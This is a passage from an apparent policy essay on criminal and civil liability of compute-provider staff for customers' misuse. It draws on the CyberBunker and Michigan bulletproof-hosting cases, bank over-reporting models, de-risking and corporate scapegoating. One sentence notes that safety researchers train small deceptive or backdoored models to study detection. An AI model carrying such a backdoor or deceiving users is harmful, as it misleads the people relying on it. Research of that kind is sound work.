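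It is also unclear whether the order reduced crime. CERT-In recorded about 1.39 million cybersecurity incidents in 2022, 1.59 million in 2023 and 2.04 million in 2024. But the order also required companies to report incidents within six hours of noticing them, so the figures could have risen even if attacks had fallen. A better measure would be how often customer records led the police to an attacker, but India has not published this figure.

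### The reseller order under the three systems

The table assumes that the provider and its chips are in the place named at the top of each column.

| Failure | European Union (NIS2) | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account manager knew the user's identity and concealed it | No penalty under NIS2; national criminal law might apply | Fine; detention if the manager knowingly helped an attack on networks | Possible prosecution, with up to a year in prison |
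| Compliance officer never checked the reseller's identity | No penalty | Fine of up to RMB 200,000 in serious cases | Up to a year in prison if the officer was legally responsible for the breach |
| Compliance officer checked fully and accepted a well-forged identity | No penalty | Probably no penalty | Probably no penalty, if the officer can prove due care |
| Chief executive ignored a regulator's order to correct the company's security | Temporary ban if the company is "essential" | Fine if directly responsible | Up to a year in prison if the order came from CERT-In |

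### The data centre in the bunker

German prosecutors used ordinary criminal law against hosting staff at CyberBunker, a data centre in a former NATO bunker in western Germany. A Dutch businessman ran it with relatives and employees. Customers did not have to give their names, could order from any email address, and paid more than 90% of the rent in Bitcoin. The company promised to keep them online "no matter what" and claimed to exclude only terrorism and child sexual abuse material. Such businesses are known as "bulletproof hosting".

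One CyberBunker tenant, Wall Street Market, was the world's second-largest illegal online marketplace by the end of 2017. Its users made 239,617 drug sales through servers in the bunker, and total turnover was about €41 million. Its operators were earning at least €100,000 a month in commission in 2019 and paying at most €3,735 a month in rent, according to a 2023 judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH). CyberBunker earned little from the harm it made possible, just as a compute provider would earn little from a customer's cyberattack.

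Private organisations that track online crime regularly sent CyberBunker abuse notices. Staff left about 80% of them unread and usually ignored the rest. When they did answer, they falsely promised that the abuse would stop, then offered the customer a new internet address or a paid "stealth service" to hide the old one.

Police raided the bunker in September 2019. In December 2021 a regional court in Trier convicted eight people of belonging to a criminal organisation. The leader received five years and nine months in prison, six others received terms ranging from two years and four months to four years and three months, and one received a suspended one-year sentence. The court acquitted all eight of aiding the specific crimes customers committed on the servers. Prosecutors appealed, but the BGH upheld the acquittals in September 2023.

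The verdicts look contradictory, but the reasoning is consistent.

1. Renting out the servers did help customers to commit crimes.
2. Someone who helps is guilty of aiding a crime only if they know, or accept as a real possibility, the essential features of that crime. The defendants expected that some customers would commit some kind of offence, but when they provided the help at issue in the charges, they did not know who was doing what.
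3. Staff who learned of a particular crime, for example from a police request, and kept hosting the site could be guilty of aiding it. The trial court had found no such act among the crimes charged.
4. Even so, CyberBunker's plan was to keep hosting customers after learning exactly what they were doing. The defendants knew this plan and joined the group that carried it out, so they were members of a criminal organisation.

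The bookkeeper, who tracked payments and sent reminders to late payers, was sentenced to three years. The courts could not establish that the bookkeeper knew of any individual crime, but knowing the business model was enough to convict. The one suspended sentence went to a defendant who had started as an intern, later falsely told the police that a customer's data was gone, and left six months before the raid.

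Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) saw no reason to relax the intent requirement for cybercrime, according to the law professor Safferling (2023) in *Doppelter Gehilfenvorsatz bei Bereitstellen von IT-Infrastruktur für Betreiber illegaler Handelsplattformen im Internet*. The judges thought that lawmakers had already dealt with any gap by creating a new offence of running an online marketplace for crime.

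Under a German safe harbour based on EU law, a hosting company and its staff are not responsible for customers' stored material if they do not know about it. The BGH also held that this rule protects only neutral storage and did not cover the defendants, because CyberBunker had built its service around hiding customers from the police.

Staff at an ordinary compute provider would be harder to prosecute in this way, because German law requires members of a criminal organisation to share an aim beyond each person's wish to make money. The judges found that the CyberBunker group had such an aim because it was ideologically committed to an internet free from state control and determined to keep the bunker running. Staff who asked customers no questions only to avoid losing sales might not share one.

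### Guilty pleas in Michigan

American prosecutors used a law against organised crime to convict four men who had run another bulletproof hosting business. According to the US Department of Justice's *Four Individuals Plead Guilty to RICO Conspiracy Involving "Bulletproof Hosting" for Cybercriminals*, criminals used the business between 2008 and 2015 to spread malware and attack banks. The malware included Zeus, which criminals had used to steal $100 million.

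All four pleaded guilty to a racketeering conspiracy, which carries up to 20 years in prison. The charge requires proof that a defendant knowingly agreed to a plan for running an enterprise through repeated crimes, but not that the defendant personally committed any of them. In this respect it is similar to Germany's criminal organisation offence.

There was strong evidence that the operators knew about the abuse. Aleksandr Grichishkin, one of two founders, regularly told staff to "resolve" abuse notices by moving the customer to clean internet addresses, according to the US Department of Justice. Pavel Stassi, who handled administration, registered hosting and financial accounts with stolen or false identities, SecurityWeek reported. Grichishkin received five years in prison, according to TechRadar's *US jails man behind 'bulletproof hosting' service*. Stassi received two years and Aleksandr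 Skorodumov, the lead system administrator, received four, according to CyberScoop's *'Bulletproof' hosting operators sentenced for role in aiding spread of Zeus malware*.

In both countries, low-ranking staff went to prison for joining a business designed to protect criminals. Neither case involved an employee who was careless about a customer at a company with mostly lawful clients. In the reseller order, the equivalent would be an account manager who learned that police were looking for the hidden user and helped move the work to another account.

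A notice can give staff the knowledge that liability requires. Under the BGH's reasoning, a compliance officer who read a police letter describing a customer's crime, then decided to keep that customer's servers running, could be guilty of aiding the crime. American courts have been more lenient in copyright cases, where *Cox* allows a provider to keep serving customers after warnings about them. But the BGH's reasoning also gives staff a reason not to open police letters. A regulator could weaken that incentive by sending notices to a named officer and requiring a signed reply within a few days.

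## Refused customers, defensive reports and departing staff

A compliance officer who fears a penalty can refuse customers who look unusual, report almost everyone to the authorities, or find another job. These responses are all legal, and they protect the officer whether or not they protect anyone else. Economists call it over-deterrence when a threat discourages lawful and useful activity as well as wrongdoing.

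Under strict liability, the expected loss of $500 calculated earlier would lead the compliance officer to refuse even an order with no warning signs, while the account manager would still pursue the $60,000 commission. But an officer who blocks an order worth $8 million in profit will have to explain the decision to the sales department and probably to the chief executive. Nobody will argue for a university laboratory whose $20,000 order would bring in $3,000. The officer will therefore mostly refuse small customers, although the big order is the one that could train a dangerous model. Hamdani worried that liability would drive honest customers away through higher prices, but these customers would be refused whatever they offered to pay.

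### Five hundred false alarms

Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, of whom 10 are dangerous. Its check flags 90% of the dangerous customers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 9 dangerous customers and about 500 honest ones, so about 98% of the customers it flags have done nothing wrong.

If the officer refuses everyone on the list, the provider turns away about 55 honest customers for each dangerous one. For half the customers on the list to be dangerous, the check could wrongly flag only about one in 1,100 honest customers. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook 3% of other work for training, and it only had to recognise training, most of which is harmless.

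A personal penalty also gives the officer a reason to make the check cruder, because the law punishes the officer for missing a dangerous customer but not for flagging an honest one. Suppose a stricter setting would catch the tenth dangerous customer but flag 20% of the honest ones. The officer would escape blame for one missed customer, and about 1,500 more honest customers would come under suspicion.

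### Crying wolf

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled the same imbalance in banking. A bank pays to monitor a transaction, receives an imperfect signal about whether it is money laundering, and decides whether to report it. The authorities use the reports to choose what to investigate. They fine the bank if they prosecute laundering that it did not report, but a report on an honest customer costs the bank only the paperwork. A bank that has monitored a transaction will report it if:

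chance that it is laundering × chance that the authorities uncover it × fine > cost of reporting

Some invented numbers show what happens as the fine rises.

1. One transaction in 100 is laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. After a suspicious signal, the chance of laundering is 8.3%. After a reassuring one, it is 0.11%.
2. Monitoring costs $9 per transaction and a report costs $500. The authorities uncover 5% of the laundering that the bank does not report.
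3. If the fine is below $140,000, the bank saves money by not monitoring at all, so it reports nothing.
4. Between $140,000 and about $8.9 million, it monitors and reports only the suspicious transactions.
5. Above $8.9 million, it reports every transaction, because even a 0.11% chance of laundering is too expensive to ignore.

In the model, when the bank reports every transaction, the authorities prosecute only as many launderers as they would without any reports, even though the bank has paid to write the reports.

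Takáts also found that the fine should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The authorities investigate serious crimes harder, so a missed report is riskier for the bank even if the fine stays the same. If they uncovered half of all unreported laundering in the example, the bank would start reporting everything once the fine reached $892,000. After an AI catastrophe, investigators would probably trace the chips, so even a seemingly moderate personal penalty could make an officer report everybody.

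The model fits small orders better than large ones. It assumes that the bank can say only yes or no, while a provider could describe a large training run in detail. An office that received a few dozen such reports a year could read them all.

### Millions of reports

Takáts thought American experience fitted the model. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Banks' suspicious activity reports grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999. The evidence is thin because the attacks of September 2001 changed what investigators worked on. Reporting has kept growing. Financial firms of all kinds filed 4.3 million reports in the 2022 fiscal year and 4.8 million in 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

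Critics of the system and the people who run it measure the usefulness of reports differently. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a study by the Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby group, found that 19 large banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to follow-up from investigators. That figure probably understates use, because officials can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that more than 72% of staff at six federal law-enforcement agencies used the reports in investigations.

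Figures from the tax agency's criminal investigators help reconcile the two. In 2025, 88.6% of the cases they opened had at least one report or other filing about the main suspect, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with one. Anthony (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, estimated that about 275 of these investigations started from a report. The paper's title, *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, compares that number with all filings, most of which are routine notices of large cash payments. Compared with only the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, the rate is about one in 17,000, counting just this agency's investigations. FinCEN also linked 5,957 FBI arrests to filings but did not say how many of those cases began with one.

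Suspicious activity reports seem to help investigators mainly after they have a suspect. A compute provider could offer much of that benefit by keeping good customer records and producing them on request, which would take far less work than reporting. A bank survey described by Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, put the average report at 21.41 hours of work, ten times FinCEN's estimate. If that average held for all 4.8 million reports, they would occupy about 51,000 people full-time. The survey came from the banks' lobby, so the real figure may well be lower.

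Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with similar banks they did not inspect. Inspected banks filed about 18% more reports afterwards. The authorities rated each report, and the number of good reports rose about as much as the number of poor ones. The increase came from inspections that led to formal action, from a letter of reprimand to a fine. *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024) added that the extra reports included some that mattered to investigators, and that banks may have become better at screening.

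dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, reached a gloomier conclusion about Italy between 2009 and 2012, after the country had told banks to rely more on their own judgement. They thought that bankers were reporting more innocent customers and missing fewer launderers, although they inferred the second change from a model. The studies asked different questions, and both results are possible in Takáts's framework. A reprimand to a lax bank can move it into the useful range, while pressure on every bank can push some of them past it. Neither study isolated penalties on individuals.

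### Accounts that banks closed

Banks have also protected themselves by dropping whole groups of customers. In 2013 Barclays told Dahabshiil, a large money-transfer firm serving Somalia, that it would close its account, and the firm won a court injunction that delayed the closure. HSBC paid American authorities $1.9 billion over money-laundering failures in 2012. In 2014 it closed the account of the Finsbury Park Mosque in London, telling the mosque that the account was outside its "risk appetite".

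A 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an American non-profit, found that about two-thirds of US charities working abroad had trouble with their banks. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, and only about 6% had lost an account. Whole countries can lose access too, because small countries' banks need accounts at large international banks to move money across borders. In a 2015 World Bank survey, about half of banking authorities reported a decline in these accounts, and the Caribbean was affected most.

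Legal but risky trades get similar treatment. American banks that serve cannabis businesses must file reports on them because the drug is still restricted under federal law. About 80% of these reports record only that the customer is in the trade, and about 13% record that the bank ended the relationship, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025). These are shares of reports, so we cannot tell from them how many customers lost their accounts.

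It is hard to say how much of this penalties caused. Banks may drop charities and small money-transfer firms simply because they bring in little profit. Most of the threat also came from fines on the banks themselves. Personal liability would add to this existing pressure, but nobody has measured by how much. The VPN firms that left India are even weaker evidence, because they objected to the record-keeping itself.

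### Compliance officers who leave

Court Golumbic, who headed financial crime compliance at Goldman Sachs, argued that cases against individual officers were driving good people out of the profession. In *The Big Chill*, he cited a Wall Street Journal report that three times as many senior compliance executives left banks in 2015 as in 2014. In a 2016 survey by DLA Piper, 60% of chief compliance officers said the risk of personal liability would make them think harder about future jobs.

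The same survey found that 81% of compliance officers had become more apprehensive about their own liability (Corporate Compliance Insights' *Inaugural survey shows tension between heightened personal liability and limited resources*). In the 2017 edition, compliance officers were less worried than the year before, though 67% were still at least somewhat concerned, as were 82% of company directors (Corporate Compliance Insights' *Second annual survey shows lower, but still high, concern from compliance executives* (2017)). Thomson Reuters (2015) reported that 93% of practitioners voting at one of its events expected officers' liability to increase within a year.

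These figures are a far better measure of worry than of departures. The tripling in 2015 covers a single year, and executives may leave one bank for a better salary at another. Golumbic also argued that regulators should treat people in his own job more gently. The resignations of Indian directors are stronger evidence that liability drives people away.

A proposed penalty can cause alarm even if the authorities later withdraw it. In December 2015 New York's financial regulator proposed that chief compliance officers certify their bank's controls each year, with possible criminal penalties for false or incorrect certificates. The final rule dropped the criminal penalties, but Golumbic thought the proposal still added to officers' anxiety. Legislators writing rules for compute providers should expect experienced officers, who can most easily find other work, to react to the first draft.

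### Who would be refused computing power

Egan and Heim's warning signs would fit many honest customers. A start-up founded last month has almost no registry history, and its money may come from investment funds whose owners are hard to trace. A foreign researcher may have studied or worked in a country of concern. A university laboratory may use almost nothing for months, then ask for hundreds of chips before a conference deadline.

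Some safety researchers train small models to deceive their users or hide a backdoor, to learn how to detect such behaviour. An honest description of this work would alarm a compliance officer, and the provider cannot read the files to confirm it. A researcher would probably get the chips sooner by writing something vague on the form, such as "language model experiments".

Most of these customers need far less computing than a leading model does, so a high threshold would not affect them. They would be at risk if the threshold were low or if staff were also liable for misuse, which can come from an account of any size. If providers shared information, a dangerous customer would find it harder to move from one to another, but one wrong entry on a shared list could also shut a start-up out of the whole market.

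### When wrongful refusals are worth accepting

Supporters of strict checks can reply that 500 disappointed customers matter little beside one catastrophe. Whether they are right depends on how likely the catastrophe is and whether a refusal would prevent it. For the provider with 10,000 customers, refusing everyone on the list is better than approving them all if:

9 × chance that a dangerous customer causes the harm × chance that refusal prevents it × size of the harm > 500 × loss from each wrongful refusal

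Suppose each wrongful refusal costs society $200,000 in lost or delayed work, or $100 million in total. The table shows how likely each dangerous customer must be to cause the harm for the refusals to be worthwhile. It assumes that refusal prevents the harm one time in three for a large training run and one time in twenty for misuse. The misuse figure is lower because an attacker needs only a few chips and can easily find them elsewhere.

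| Size of the harm | Minimum chance, large training run | Minimum chance, misuse |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 33% | Never worthwhile |
| $1 billion | 3.3% | 22% |
| $10 billion | 0.33% | 2.2% |
| $1 trillion | 0.0033% | 0.022% |

The supporters' argument is strong for the largest harms, where even a tiny chance is enough to justify refusing a customer. But the provider could examine the 509 flagged customers more closely before refusing anyone. If a closer check cost $5,000 per customer, cleared 95% of the honest customers and let one of the nine dangerous ones through, the total cost would be about $7.5 million. Refusing everybody would cost $92.5 million more and stop one more dangerous customer. For a harm of $10 billion from a large training run, the extra cost would be justified only if that customer had at least a 2.8% chance of causing it. For a harm of $1 trillion, the chance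 would need to be at least 0.028%.

Nobody knows these probabilities, and the harms are so large that a small change in a guess reverses the answer. Refusing customers could also raise the risk if it stopped safety researchers from finding a flaw.

Even a government that believed the higher estimates would have little reason to rely on employees' fear of liability. The officer's expected loss is $500 whether the customer could do $100 million or $1 trillion of damage, so that fear would not make officers more likely to refuse the most dangerous customers. The government could instead order providers to withhold very large amounts of computing from anyone they had not fully checked, and protect the staff who obeyed.

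### Punishing only knowledge

If the law punished only employees who knew that a customer was dangerous, the officer would have no expected loss on ordinary orders and no reason to refuse them. A recklessness standard would keep most of this benefit without rewarding staff who avoid asking questions.

American regulators have proposed raising the threshold for enforcement against banks over their anti-money-laundering programmes. Under the U.S. Code, a bank should direct more of its anti-money-laundering effort to higher-risk customers. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed that a bank that had properly set up its programme would generally face enforcement only for a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, but neither rule was final in October, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

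Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026) notes that FinCEN's director said in a 2014 speech, before the proposal, that the agency brought civil cases over "pervasive and systemic, or egregious, failures". Officers kept worrying after the speech, and the number of reports continued to rise. A binding rule may reassure people more than the speech did, but probably only after regulators have visibly kept to it for several years.

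A compute provider would need a different threshold from a bank. A bank handles so many transactions that one mistake is weak evidence about its programme, while a mid-sized provider may receive one order for 10,000 chips in a year. A rule limited to systemic failures would excuse an officer who recklessly approved that order. That rule would suit small accounts, and officers would be liable for a single reckless approval only on the largest orders.

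### Reporting and waiting

Under Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank employee who suspects that a payment involves criminal money can report it and ask for consent to process it. If the authorities do not object within seven working days, the employee can go ahead without committing a money-laundering offence. If they do object, they have another 31 days to act, and a court can give them longer.

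A similar safe harbour would suit the reseller order. The compliance officer would report the doubts about who will really use the chips, and the provider would hold the chips back until the regulator replied or the deadline passed. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 idle chips cost $480,000 a day, so ten days would use up more than half of the $8 million profit. The provider could avoid most of this loss by reporting during the weeks of negotiation. If the deadline passed without a reply, the officer would be protected from liability even though the order could still harm the public. For the largest orders, the regulator should have to answer before the work starts.

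Free protection would encourage the officer to report everyone, as in Takáts's model. Takáts suggested a period without fines for banks that report well and a fee for each report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole. For compute, it would be simpler to offer the safe harbour only above a size threshold and to require a specific reason for suspicion. As Tuch objects, an officer whom a report fully protects also has less reason to keep investigating, so the protection should end if the officer learns something new and does not pass it on.

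*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a safe harbour for AI developers that does not depend on reporting. Developers could opt in to oversight by a government-authorised private body, and those that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. If the scheme covered compute providers, the private body would certify their customer checks, and staff who carried out the checks properly would be protected. Much would depend on whether the private bodies competed for clients by lowering their standards, which the proposal includes safeguards against.

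### Asking the regulator first

An officer could also ask for a ruling before approving an order. The US Justice Department offers such rulings on foreign bribery. A company describes a planned deal, and the department says within 30 days whether it would take enforcement action. It has published fewer than 100 opinions since 1980, probably because few companies want to describe a questionable deal to a prosecutor.

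Rulings would be more useful if customers could apply for them. A start-up or university laboratory could pass one full check and show the result to every provider. This would reduce the cost of accepting small customers and correct mistakes on a shared list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's old opinions on cloud computing show how much an official answer can protect people who relied on it, even after the policy changes.

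The official who signs the ruling would have the same incentives as the compliance officer, though. The press might report one approval that went wrong but would not report a hundred start-ups still waiting. Officials would need a deadline, with automatic approval for small customers. A hidden user with a good false identity might also obtain a ruling, so the ruling should not protect any employee who knew the application was false.

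### Penalties for refusing

The most direct remedy is to make refusing customers risky too. An August 2025 executive order, "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans", directed regulators to look for banks that had turned customers away over politics, religion or lawful business, and to penalise them where the law allowed.

A penalty on the compliance officer for unjustified refusals would have to offset the officer's $500 expected loss from approving a customer. If the regulator reviewed one refusal in 100, it would need to fine the officer $50,000 for each unjustified one it found. Officers would then risk punishment whether they approved or refused a customer, which is a good reason to leave. Unjustified refusals would also be hard to prove, because a provider can nearly always claim that it had no chips to spare.

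The duty would work better if it fell on the provider. The law could require the provider to give refused customers a reason and let them appeal to the regulator. In banking, the law forbids staff to tell a customer about a suspicious activity report, and a dangerous developer could learn from a detailed refusal how to disguise the next application. The regulator would therefore have to see the full file, while the customer received only a short explanation. The regulator could also compare refusal rates between providers. A provider that turned away five times as many university laboratories as its competitors would need to explain why, even if each refusal looked reasonable on its own.

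## Who is blamed when a check fails

If the provider approves the reseller order and the hidden user trains a dangerous model, investigators will soon find the compliance officer's signature on the contract. They will find no comparable record from the chief executive, who set the sales targets and the compliance budget but does not sign off on customer checks.

When a check fails, blame can move down to someone who lacked the authority or money to prevent the failure. This can happen without bad faith, because it is easier to prove that someone signed off on a check than to prove how the budget affected it. A company can also blame individuals deliberately to reduce its own penalty, since prosecutors reward companies for evidence against their staff. Senior managers usually control what evidence the company hands over.

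### Charges after American settlements

The US Justice Department often settles criminal cases against companies without a conviction. Under a deferred or non-prosecution agreement, the company typically admits the facts, pays a penalty and promises reforms, and prosecutors drop the charges or never file them. A company can commit a federal crime only through the people who act for it, so each agreement implies that at least one person broke the law.

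*The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (Garrett, 2015) studied 306 of these agreements from 2001 to 2014. Prosecutors charged officers or employees at only 104 of the companies (34%). The 414 people charged included 26 chief executives, 28 chief financial officers, 13 presidents and 59 vice-presidents, so about 70% held other, mostly lower, posts.

Of the 414 people charged, 266 pleaded guilty and 42 were convicted at trial. Only 128 of those convicted went to jail, for an average of 40 months. A total of 144 people paid fines averaging $382,000, and some of them may also have gone to jail. The cases against 52 people failed before trial, and 11 people were acquitted. Garrett considered this 15% failure rate far higher than usual for federal white-collar cases.

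Most of the people charged were middle managers, which fits Garrett's worry that senior staff might stay out of trouble while lower-level employees were "thrown under the bus". But the counts can't show whether those managers were the real culprits. The opposite complaint is that the company is the scapegoat, as in Garrett's title, and takes the punishment while the guilty employees go free. The figures support this too, since prosecutors charged no individuals at two-thirds of the companies.

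In September 2015 Sally Yates, then deputy attorney general, announced that companies would get no credit for cooperating unless they gave prosecutors all the relevant facts about the individuals involved. Garrett (2020), in *Declining Corporate Prosecutions*, found no rise in individual charges afterwards. From 2001 to 2018, prosecutors charged individuals in 134 of 497 settlements, or 27%. The share fell largely because a 2015 programme for Swiss banks produced many settlements without charges against anyone. In 2017 and 2018 it was 32%, close to its level before the fall. Yates's successor, Rod Rosenstein, acknowledged in 2018 that prosecutors had not always enforced the policy strictly, because doing so would have obstructed settlements.

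These agreements have since become rarer. *Corporate Prosecution Doldrums*, by Public Citizen, a campaign group that wants tougher enforcement, counted 11 in the 2022 fiscal year. Paul, Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* counted eight in 2025, along with 21 guilty pleas by companies. With so few a year, a handful of cases can greatly change the share in which individuals face charges.

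### British admissions that failed in court

Britain's experience gives a clearer reason to be wary of a company's account of its own staff. Until recently, prosecutors could usually convict a British company of fraud only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind and will" had committed the crime. A company that wanted to settle therefore had to accept that particular senior people were guilty.

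Sarclad, Tesco, Güralp and a subsidiary of Serco each made a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA). Prosecutors charged 11 people from these companies and convicted none of them, according to DLA Piper's *The Serco episode concludes* (2021). At Sarclad, which makes technology for the metals industry, a jury cleared three men of conspiring to pay bribes over 27 overseas contracts, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Three individuals acquitted as SFO confirms DPA with Sarclad* (2019). The supermarket chain Tesco paid about £129 million and agreed that three executives had committed fraud. A judge found too little evidence against two of them, and prosecutors offered none against the third. The agreement, which named all three, became public later on the day the third was acquitted.

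The Serco case collapsed in 2021 after prosecutors admitted during the trial that they had misclassified board minutes showing that the two defendants had acted with their superiors' knowledge. The judge refused to delay the trial and directed the jury to acquit. The company had already accepted that the two were responsible, as part of a settlement that included a £19.2 million penalty.

In March 2023 the UK's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) secured its first conviction of an individual in connection with a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), after companies had signed 12 of them. The individual pleaded guilty, according to Mondaq's *SFO secures first conviction of an individual for DPA-related conduct* (2023). A week later the SFO offered no evidence against three former executives of the outsourcing company G4S, ten years after that investigation began (Dixon, 2023, *Serious questions about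 fairness of deferred prosecution agreements*). *The new enforcement playbook* (Brown and Smart, 2026) still describes prosecutions of individuals as challenging.

A company can settle when prosecutors have a realistic prospect of conviction, but a jury must be sure of guilt, so the acquittals do not prove that the employees were innocent. Still, a company facing a long and expensive trial has little reason to test the case against a former employee. Red Lion Chambers' *The Evolving Landscape of Deferred Prosecution Agreements* reports that juries acquitted three employees of Güralp, a small seismology firm, on essentially the facts that the company had accepted. Despite the acquittals, the High Court later held Güralp to the unpaid terms of its agreement.

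Since September 2025, prosecutors in Britain have been able to charge a large organisation with failing to prevent fraud without proving that a senior manager took part. A law on compute providers could go further and penalise them for failing to make a check. A provider could then admit that it never asked a reseller who would use the chips, without saying that anyone had committed a crime.

### What a company earns by naming names

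In March 2026 the Department of Justice adopted a single policy for almost all criminal cases against companies. It will normally not prosecute a company that voluntarily discloses a crime, cooperates fully and fixes the problem. A company that reports in good faith but too late to qualify can still have its fine cut by 50% to 75% from the bottom of the official fine range, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). A provider whose range started at $20 million would save $10 million to $15 million.

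The policy keeps the core of the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* of 2025, which requires companies to name everyone involved "regardless of their position, status, or seniority". Prosecutors also look at whether the company disciplined the supervisors of the people responsible, and at how much money and authority its compliance staff had. On paper, a provider cannot earn full credit by naming only one compliance officer, but prosecutors learn about the supervisors largely from the company.

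A company also has an interest in somebody's conviction, because under the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, prosecutors deciding whether to charge a company consider whether the prosecution of the individuals responsible is adequate. Public Citizen expects companies to respond by posing as blameless victims of a few bad employees. It cites Boeing, which settled over its 737 Max aircraft while prosecutors took only one person to trial, who was acquitted. In a contrasting case from the same report, Uber settled over a data breach it had concealed from federal investigators, and a court convicted its former chief security officer, a senior executive.

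Outsiders often cannot tell whether employees blamed for a failed check were treated fairly. Supermicro's dismissals of sales and support staff may have been fair, but the public has only the company's summary of its investigation.

### Who could have stopped the reseller

A fair investigation of the reseller order would start with what each person knew and could have changed, and would treat the compliance officer's signature as one piece of evidence among several.

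| Person | What they knew | What they controlled | Fair grounds for blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account manager | The reseller's evasive answers on the telephone | Whether those answers reached the file | Leaving them out, or inventing better ones |
| Compliance officer | The documents, which did not name the real user | Whether to sign | Signing without asking who the user was |
| Chief executive | Sales figures, and any requests for more compliance staff | Targets, commissions, staffing, and whether a refusal was final | Overruling a refusal, or ignoring evidence that staff could not do the checks |

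A lack of resources excuses only some failures. Suppose the compliance officer handles 200 orders a year and a full check takes 20 hours. Checking every order would take 4,000 hours, but the officer works about 1,800, enough to check 90 orders fully. If a dangerous customer is among the other 110, most of the blame belongs to whoever refused to hire more staff. But the reseller's order for 10,000 chips is probably the largest of the year and should have been among the 90. An officer who spent the time on smaller orders instead chose badly.

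Blame also depends on how the provider set up the check. If the order form had no box for the name of the eventual user, the account manager may never have thought to pass on the reseller's evasive answers, and the officer may have assumed that a completed form meant the check was complete. Whoever designed or approved the form would then have contributed more to the failure than either of them. Punishing the officer would not fix the form, and the next reseller would fill in the same one.

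### When software makes the check

Providers will increasingly leave customer checks to software, including AI systems that read company documents and recommend a decision, but someone may still have to sign off on the recommendations. Suppose a compliance officer signs 60 in an eight-hour day, which allows eight minutes for each. If the system wrongly clears one customer in 1,000, an error will reach the officer about once every 17 working days. Rereading the files will almost never change the result, so the officer will probably stop doing it.

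The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The officer's signature makes it look as if a human made the decision, but the important choices were how many errors to accept, how thoroughly to test the system and how many approvals one person should sign. An executive made those choices or let a supplier make them. Blaming the officer would be fair only if the officer had enough time, information and power to disagree.

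Software also makes it harder to prove what someone knew. Suppose the AI system gives the reseller a high risk score, but the provider has set it to show staff only the highest 1% of scores, and this one falls just below. The warning is in the provider's records, but nobody has read it. The compliance officer neither knew about the risk nor avoided learning about it. The person who chose the 1% may have wanted to avoid bad news, or a lower cut-off may have produced thousands of false alarms. Investigators would need to know the reasons for that setting, so the provider should have to record them and who approved it.

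If the provider buys the check from another company, each can blame the other. Eckstein and Shapira, in *Compliance Gatekeepers*, argue that managers who hire outside compliance advisers are buying "plausible deniability". The managers can claim that they relied on the experts, and the experts that they relied on what the managers told them. Eckstein and Shapira would give companies credit for using outside experts only if those experts face a real threat of liability, or at least have to disclose their work. A similar rule for compute would prevent a provider from using a supplier's clean report in its defence unless the regulator could inspect how the supplier's system had reached it.

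For the few largest orders, a provider can avoid most of these problems by having a person do the whole check with help from software. It would then be reasonable to hold an officer who had 20 hours for the reseller order responsible for the result. Checking thousands of small accounts this way is impractical, so responsibility for those checks belongs with whoever decided that the system was good enough.

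### Answering for somebody else's crime

Even an officer who had the time and authority to carry out a check did not train the dangerous model. The business ethicist Miguel Alzola objected in 2017 that gatekeeper liability is unfair because it punishes one person for another's crime. Economists usually answer that it is an efficient way to prevent harm, but this does not meet the objection. Jailing criminals' relatives might also prevent some crimes efficiently, and almost everyone would consider it unjust.

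A compliance officer can do wrong without committing the customer's crime. A lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer did not cause the danger, but accepted a job that swimmers rely on and failed to do it. The officer has also accepted a protective role, and other people leave the checking to the officer. Signing a reseller's contract after a colleague warned that the company was a front would be a serious failure in that role, whatever the hidden user did next.

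This reply justifies less than supporters of harsh penalties may want. It justifies blaming someone who fails to act on clear warnings, but not someone deceived by a well-forged identity, since a lifeguard who watches carefully but misses a swimmer in the fog has kept their promise. It supports a penalty proportionate to the neglect rather than to the customer's crime. It also assumes that the person really accepted the role and had the means to carry it out, which is hardly true of an employee whose manager added "compliance officer" to their existing job title without giving them the power to refuse an order.

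The lifeguard argument does not apply to the account manager, who never promised to protect the public. But someone who knowingly helps the reseller hide its user is taking part in a deception, and condemning that requires no theory of gatekeepers.

### Two officers, one mistake

Suppose two compliance officers at different providers each approve a new reseller without asking who will use the chips. One reseller serves a film studio. The other serves a group that trains a model for cyberattacks, which then disable hospitals' computer systems. The first officer will probably never hear about the mistake, while the second may face a criminal investigation.

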